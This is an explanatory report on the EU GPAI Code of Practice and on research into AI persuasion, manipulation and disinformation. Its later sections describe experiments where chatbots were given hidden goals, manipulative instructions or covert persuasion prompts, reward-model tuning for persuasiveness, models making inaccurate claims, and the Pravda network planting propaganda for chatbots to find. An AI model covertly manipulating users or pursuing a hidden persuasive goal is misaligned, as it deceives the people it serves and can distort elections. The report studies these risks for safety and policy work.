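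The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study released on 28 October, examines how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on the division of the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set priorities for providers and draw up a detailed checklist. This should help companies that have never had a risk committee. A checklist can confirm that the committee exists, but the AI Office would need other evidence, such as records of past decisions, to find out whether the committee can stop a release.

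### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code allows lighter treatment of a given risk when a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". This way, a company does not have to repeat every test for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

A reference model must have completed the full procedure with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also qualify. In both cases, there must be no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, and the signatory must know the model well. A competitor's model will rarely qualify, because the signatory would need its parameters and everything else a full assessment requires.

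The new model must meet three conditions. First, the signatory must not foresee a materially different scenario for the risk. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the signatory must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

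The signatory then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model meets the conditions for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates. The signatory still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in the Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the missing parts of the assessment.

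By late 2026, few new frontier models are likely to score as low as those of early 2025, so the rule mainly helps providers of smaller and cheaper models. One weakness is that a similarly safe model can apparently become the reference for the next one. Several negligible increases could then add up to a considerable one without any outside evaluator having tested for it. The Code requires a margin for uncertainty in each comparison but does not limit how many comparisons can be chained together.

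### What the public gets to see

The AI Office receives the Framework unredacted, and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public may see very little of either. According to AI Act Documents, Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and of the safeguards. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model.

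AI Frontiers overlooks this condition and treats publication as a general requirement. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the measure more accurately and criticises it for greatly reducing public scrutiny. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, members of the European Parliament including Benifei and McNamara made a related complaint when the Code appeared, accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the risk assessment provisions.

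Companies have a good case for keeping some details secret, such as how a tester got past a safeguard against weapons research. The case for keeping the tiers secret is weaker, because an outside researcher who cannot see where a company has set them cannot argue that they are in the wrong place.

### Providers set their own bar

The most common criticism is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories with equally capable models could set different risk tiers and safety margins and reach opposite decisions while both following the Code. The people who would be harmed have no formal say in the decision, although the signatory must justify its criteria to the AI Office.

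In aviation, by contrast, Papadatos notes that the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. He wants regulators to eventually set explicit limits for AI models too, but thinks this is still hard to do for every risk because the methods are so new. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from long experience with similar parts, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model with a given test score contributes to a disaster.

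The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives several reasons for leaving so much open. It seeks to balance specific commitments with the flexibility to keep up with the technology. It tries to avoid unnecessary metrics, which companies can satisfy without becoming safer, and drops the idea of key performance indicators in favour of stricter reporting. It is also meant to encourage companies to compete in developing better safety methods, and to let them use a less burdensome method if it works at least as well. These are good reasons not to prescribe a particular test, but less convincing reasons to let a company choose the level of harm it will tolerate, which is a political question as much as a technical one.

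CSET sees an important limit on this discretion, because companies must set their criteria in advance and so cannot adjust them to suit a release. This matters because assessments that CSET cites had found that almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk. However, a signatory can update its Framework at any time, and could raise a tier shortly before its new model would reach that tier. It would have to explain the change in a log and show the new version to the AI Office within five business days, so the protection depends on whether the AI Office objects.

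### "State of the art" without an accepted test

The Code repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, which is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as working best. This definition is useful when one of several established tests is clearly better than the others. It gives a provider little guidance on a risk that nobody knows how to measure well, and the provider can defend almost any reasonable attempt. The reference to "standardised protocols" in Article 55(1) does not help either where none exist.

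The other key word, "appropriate", is at least as flexible. It means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and the signatory is the first to judge what meets that standard. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this freedom to lead companies to different interpretations and to make enforcement harder, though they accept that it may help the rules adapt.

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) examines how to establish what the standard requires in practice. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a Framework template based mainly on the Code, but warns that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company's document can therefore have all the right headings and still fall short of the Code.

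The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter wanted the AI Office to issue guidance continuously and to review the text about every two years. The European Commission has promised a review at least that often, so the first would be due by mid-2027.

### When the AI Office learns of a risk

The AI Office should see the Framework before a release, because the signatory must approve it at least two weeks beforehand and provide access within five business days of approval. But the Framework describes procedures, while the results for a particular model are in the Model Report. That report can reach the AI Office on the day the model goes on sale, and the full version may not arrive until three weeks later.

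The Code sets no period for the AI Office to examine the report before release, and the company does not need the office's approval. The stated purpose of the 15-day delay is to make it easier to bring models to market. Without a prior review, companies do not have to wait for an office with limited staff, but the office may discover a flawed assessment only after millions of people have started using the model. By then, a company that has released the parameters for download can no longer recall them.

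## Experiments on whether AI models can change people's beliefs

Researchers can test whether weaker models are as good at propaganda as advanced ones, at least when it comes to persuasion. In most of their experiments, paid participants talk for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to win them over to a political opinion.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which typically chats with a model about something non-political. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If the persuaded group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. The control group is necessary because some people change their answer even when no one tries to persuade them.

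An effect of 8 points is an average shift in opinion, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. Some researchers instead count the supporters in each group, which can give a much larger figure for the same conversation. Others use standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the participants' opinions vary. Results from different experiments are therefore often hard to compare.

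*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The average set-up shifted opinions by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and tuning shifted them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

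Opinions about well-known politicians move less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues. In one, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is still a larger effect than that of an average political advertisement. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least ten points, presumably because few people had firm opinions about it.

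### Model size

Hackenburg and colleagues compared models whose training compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Across all of them, persuasion grew by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But commercial models also differ in their post-training, in which developers adjust an already trained model with example conversations or scored answers. The researchers therefore gave a set of open models identical post-training, and among these persuasion grew by 1.83 points per tenfold increase.

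Among models that developers had post-trained with their own methods, the relation between compute and persuasion nearly disappeared. The estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted them by 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's newer post-training added 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

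*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that each increase in model size added less persuasiveness than the one before when the model wrote a single message of about 200 words.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 the least, with OpenAI's and Google's models in between. All models in the first experiment were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between the model and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are making models more persuasive. That is plausible, but developers also changed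 their post-training methods over the same period, and the experiments cannot separate the two causes.

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is therefore at best a rough guide to how persuasive a model is. It works reasonably well for models with identical post-training, but the models people use are post-trained in different ways.

### Tuning for persuasion, and small open models

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They first trained open models on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier round, but this brought no measurable gain. For their other method, they trained a "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

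Choosing among draft replies in this way increased the persuasive effect of two versions of Meta's open Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller version's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

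The small Llama model took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, a thirteenth of the Act's threshold. GPT-4o took nearly four times the threshold, according to outside estimates. The small model's provider has no duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risks. Someone who adds a reward model would probably not take on that duty either, because the reward model only chooses among replies and doesn't change the small model's parameters.

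However, the method still relied on an advanced model, since the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. They also needed tens of thousands of conversations with before-and-after ratings, which few propagandists have. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most transcripts from its later experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

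Simple fine-tuning may also work better than the 2025 result suggests. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the researchers took a model they had already trained on conspiracy material and trained it further on persuasive examples. This raised its average effect from 0.103 to 0.178 on their scale, an increase of 73%.

A provider outside the Code could reasonably argue from these results that persuasion in conversation is not specific to the most advanced models, but the argument is incomplete. With identical post-training, larger models were more persuasive, and the tuned small model only caught up with a version of GPT-4o that was already being replaced. The March 2025 version did better in a later round of the same research. A developer's own post-training also contributes to an advanced model's capabilities, so a provider cannot dismiss gains from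 it as separate.

### Instructions, personal data and conversation

The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight strategies. Telling it to supply many facts and plenty of evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. That simple instruction also worked better than appeals to the participant's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the other person's views.

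Chatbots were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between set-ups.

Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and got a different result. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut the effect of GPT-5 almost in half, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points in the share of people on the chatbot's side. In their conversations, explicit sources and numbers had no clear relation to persuasion, while calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had a strong one. The disagreement may come partly from the method, because Chen and colleagues had a model rate how prominently each chatbot used evidence on a five-point scale, rather than count its claims. They also did not assign the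 strategies at random, so a chatbot may have suggested a petition because the participant was already changing their mind.

Personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases details such as age, education and party. This increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

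A smaller, widely reported experiment had seemed to show the opposite. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had these data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such data. The original article also said that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that statement in an *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is still fairly large but not statistically significant, so the experiment was too small to settle whether the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

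Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages tailored to personality and moral values were effective in marketing, politics and health. A psychological profile may be more useful to a persuader than someone's age and party, but the larger experiments suggest that tailoring brings modest gains.

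A conversation also adapts to the person, because the model can answer each objection as it comes up. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, but they tested fewer people. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about long conversations than about personalised targeting, both of which the Code emphasises as means of manipulation.

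### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the chatbots' accuracy by having GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted any score above 50 as accurate, which is a generous cut-off. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the model's. However, all those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check provides less evidence of how well the method works on other models.

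By this measure 81% of claims were accurate. But the changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Open models fine-tuned on successful conversations | No significant change | +4.9 points |
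| Llama 405B told to invent facts, compared with the usual information prompt | No significant change | −2.5 points |

The information prompt also reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The last row of the table suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product. Telling a model to invent facts made it less truthful but no more convincing, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on this research and on Lin and colleagues' experiments, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce 25 facts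 in a few minutes probably runs out of good ones.

Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to facts, but according to Vargiu and Nai, those arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates in every country studied.

Instructing a model to persuade with facts can increase the number of false claims it makes, so a campaign can spread falsehoods without asking for them. A provider that tests accuracy only with neutral questions would miss this increase.

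### Comparison with human persuaders and advertisements

Models would add less to the danger if a campaign could get the same result by hiring people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

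The models beat every group: ordinary workers by 8.2 points, canvassers by 5.9 and debaters by 4.6. In a further experiment, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The conversations had nearly as many turns as before, so more turns do not explain the advantage. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, it remains unclear how much each contributes.

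This finding complicates the legal argument, because older models as well as the most advanced ones can write long messages quickly, although the older ones may have fewer relevant facts to draw on.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so the accuracy of a campaign's claims depends heavily on which model it uses.

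In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots had the advantage of much more of each participant's time, which people outside the experiment would have to be willing to give.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which reading such messages changed opinions on policies including a ban on assault weapons. A propagandist can post thousands of these messages without needing anyone to agree to a conversation.

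### Manipulation as distinct from persuasion

Most of these experiments measure whether people changed their minds, not whether the model bypassed their judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tried to measure both. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. For others, the model also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with one-sided information.

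Another model searched the conversations on public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% without such instructions.

More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and made more people willing to sign a petition, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. On health, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure a model's tendency to manipulate separately from its success in doing so.

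The results from India also differed significantly from those from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Providers should therefore be careful about applying British or American results to voters in the EU's 27 countries.

### How long the effects last, and whether people act on them

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Such conversations would therefore help a campaign most in the last weeks before a vote.

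It is less certain that a changed opinion leads to a changed vote. Lin and colleagues measured support for candidates, not ballots cast. The best evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment on small donations, in which Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that once raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers also cite earlier work in which effects on opinions and on actions were unrelated, so a model that changes people's opinions may not be equally good at getting them to vote.

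### From paid conversations to everyday use

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a service similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of those who had used the normal version had one openly persuasive chat on the same subject.

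Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which was not statistically significant, and by 21 points after the open chat.

One reason was that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity was not the only reason, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the message reached. The hidden arguments were probably also too brief, with a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

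Participants also rated the persuasive version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. This perceived bias may weaken the persuasion itself, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that models persuade less when people think they are politically biased.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily change its users' politics with a hidden instruction. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains its model to persuade, because Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions. It also does not cover a campaign that contacts voters itself and argues openly. If people replied, such a campaign would be closer to the single chat.

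Unlike the others, the experiment provides a figure for how often a persuasive message reaches anyone, which a provider can use in its risk assessment. If a conversation moves opinions by ten points but only one voter in a hundred has it, the average shift across all voters is a tenth of a point. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring this exposure along with persuasiveness, and note that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

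## AI and disinformation outside the laboratory

Companies that run AI models can sometimes catch an influence operation while its organisers are still writing the posts, because the prompts pass through their servers. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the accounts they catch and describe selected cases in public reports. Their investigators also search the web for the generated texts to find out where they appeared and how many people saw them.

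To compare operations, both companies use the Breakout Scale of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The scale measures how far content has spread, but not how many people believed it. It runs from Category One, where an operation stays within a single community on a single platform, to Category Six. A Category Three operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and a Category Four operation has reached mainstream media.

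### Influence operations that used AI models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that ran about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The agency used Anthropic's model Claude to write articles or rewrite real news stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts promoted the articles.

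Hardly anyone outside the network seems to have responded. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two and says it stepped in before the sites could build an audience. The agency promoted whichever political side its customers paid for, so it may have had a reason to impress them with the number of articles it produced, even if nobody read them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that is close to an experiment on distribution. Users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each under a different account. The most popular post got more than 150,000 views and the least popular got 57. The account with the most popular post had over 600,000 followers and the one with the least popular had 827, so OpenAI thinks follower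 counts mattered more than the use of AI. Relative to followers, the gap is much smaller, at about one view for every four followers against one for every 14 or 15.

OpenAI also banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports by the same user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and the use of Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on local computers. But the campaign videos that OpenAI found on YouTube had single-digit views, and the campaign's most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days.

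A campaign aimed partly at Germany, France and Poland did slightly better. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the campaign's fake think tank, whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts, but copied most of the research on the think tank's website from real scholars. Individual posts got few views, though the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

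The operations with the widest reach used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found that content spread furthest through state media, including radio and global television. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a local radio station. Two of the operations OpenAI exposed had almost no success on social media but reached the low end of Category Four by placing articles on news sites in Argentina and several African countries. One of these operations published under the name of an academic who apparently does not exist.

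The European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), the EU's diplomatic service, analysed 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation observed online in 2025. It found that 147, or 27%, involved AI, up from 41 incidents the year before. It describes much of the AI material as low in quality, with little organic engagement, because the operators put quantity first.

All of these sources can miss the most successful operations. A propagandist who runs an open model on a private computer sends no prompts to an AI company, and a campaign that nobody recognises as fake will not appear in any report. The EEAS also warns that its sample is selective. Of the content it found, 88% was on X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most other platforms.

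Anthropic says that none of the influence operations used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This bears on whether the AI Act covers the risk, because a provider could cite it as evidence that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. But the operators may have found those models too expensive or too well guarded.

### False answers to ordinary questions

Chatbots also mislead people when no propagandist is involved. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and similar qualities.

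The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. This figure includes answers with sourcing problems as well as inaccurate ones, although headlines often treat it as the share of false answers. According to The Sofia Globe's *AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, mainly because of its sourcing. The EBU and BBC found a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

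On questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a test published in February 2025 to 37% in the new test, ASIS International reports.

### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a US company that tracks false claims, measures something narrower. It picks ten false claims from the news and gives each chatbot three prompts about each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes it is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. With 11 chatbots, this produces 330 answers.

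| Month of test | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rise from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. But the chatbots also debunked more claims in 2025, because they had stopped declining to answer. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether this is progress depends on how one weighs refusals against false answers. A voter may be less likely to look elsewhere after a confident false answer than after no answer.

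The rate also changes a lot from month to month. It was 28% in June, according to Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). With only ten claims, one that every chatbot repeats in all three versions adds ten points to the rate. The jump from July to August may therefore reflect the selection of claims more than the models. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

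Averages also hide differences between companies. *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (Dataconomy, 2025) reports a rate of 37% for the French company Mistral in both August 2024 and August 2025, so its chatbot did not contribute to the overall rise.

NewsGuard also tested chatbots in seven languages and found that they repeated more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). In Russian and Chinese, they repeated the false claim or gave no answer more than half the time. A provider that tests its model only in English could therefore underestimate the risk in the EU, which has 24 official languages.

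NewsGuard's overall rate is hard to use in a risk assessment under the Code of Practice because it combines accidental errors with help for propagandists, and the Code treats the two differently. A provider would need separate rates for the three kinds of prompt.

### Propaganda planted for chatbots to find

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), though other counts exceed 190. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to research cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), but The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a language model whose developers removed the network's sites from the training data.

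Because there were so many articles and so few people read them, researchers suspected that they were meant for machines. The practice is known as "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower figure from an academic test a month later. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating each one four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support a falsehood.

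The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. The researchers took five questions from NewsGuard, wrote three about falsehoods that major media had already debunked, and based five on details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Nearly all the citations came in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable media had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", in which a chatbot uses a bad source because it finds no good one. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

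Their figures are good evidence that people rarely meet Pravda stories by accident, at least in English, but weaker evidence against grooming, which is compatible with the data-void explanation. A network that publishes millions of articles can fill a data void, or create one by inventing an event that no reliable outlet has reason to cover. The researchers acknowledge that such gaps can be artificial. Their test also cannot show whether a false claim came from training data or from a live search. A provider would need to know this, because cleaning the training data does not stop a chatbot from finding the same story online.

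Even an answer that doesn't repeat the falsehood can give it some credibility. About ten of the 34 answers that cited the network presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

In a test from August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot noticed the false premise, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

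This comparison is useful because most people who stopped asking a chatbot would probably use a search engine instead. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time still reduces harm if people would otherwise have believed a less accurate source.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) got less favourable results when it asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. It received misinformation both before and after it had published its own articles on those images and claims. Data voids cannot fully explain the later errors, because by then a reliable source was available.

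### What researchers have counted in elections

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the UK's Alan Turing Institute counted cases of AI-generated disinformation that went viral during the 2024 elections. It found 16 in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they changed a result.

In 2025, the EEAS recorded Russian operations against elections in Germany, Poland, Romania, Moldova and the Czech Republic, among others. Before the German vote, fake accounts spread AI-generated images of the country in chaos to discredit one party and promote its opponents. In Moldova, operators made videos that impersonated real people.

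Anthropic's investigators found that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova had used Claude to turn local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language propaganda articles. The same person spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Related outlets repeated the articles so that they looked independently confirmed. Anthropic matched one of the generated texts to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but it does not know how much of the outlet's output came from Claude.

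These counts show that AI is now a normal tool in election propaganda, but they are poor evidence of its effect. A count of viral cases leaves out posts that each reach a few hundred people, even if there are thousands of such posts. An EEAS incident can be a single video or a coordinated series of posts, so the figure of 147 incidents does not show how much content there was or how many people saw it. Researchers also recognise a faked video far more easily than text that a model has written or translated, and they cannot see most private messages.

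Nobody can calculate the effect on votes from such data, because that would require knowing who saw the material, what else they saw and how they would otherwise have voted. The lack of proof that AI changed a result therefore suggests that there were no large, obvious effects, but it does not rule out a shift of half a percentage point in a close election.

### The argument that fears are overblown

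In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that generative AI will change little because production was never the main limit on misinformation. The internet already contains far more falsehoods than people read, and a small group with strong political views does most of the reading. Producing more does not increase demand. Better quality also adds little, since propagandists could already write plausible texts and edit photographs. Personalised messages still have to reach the right people and compete for their attention, and reaching them costs money even if a model writes the messages cheaply.

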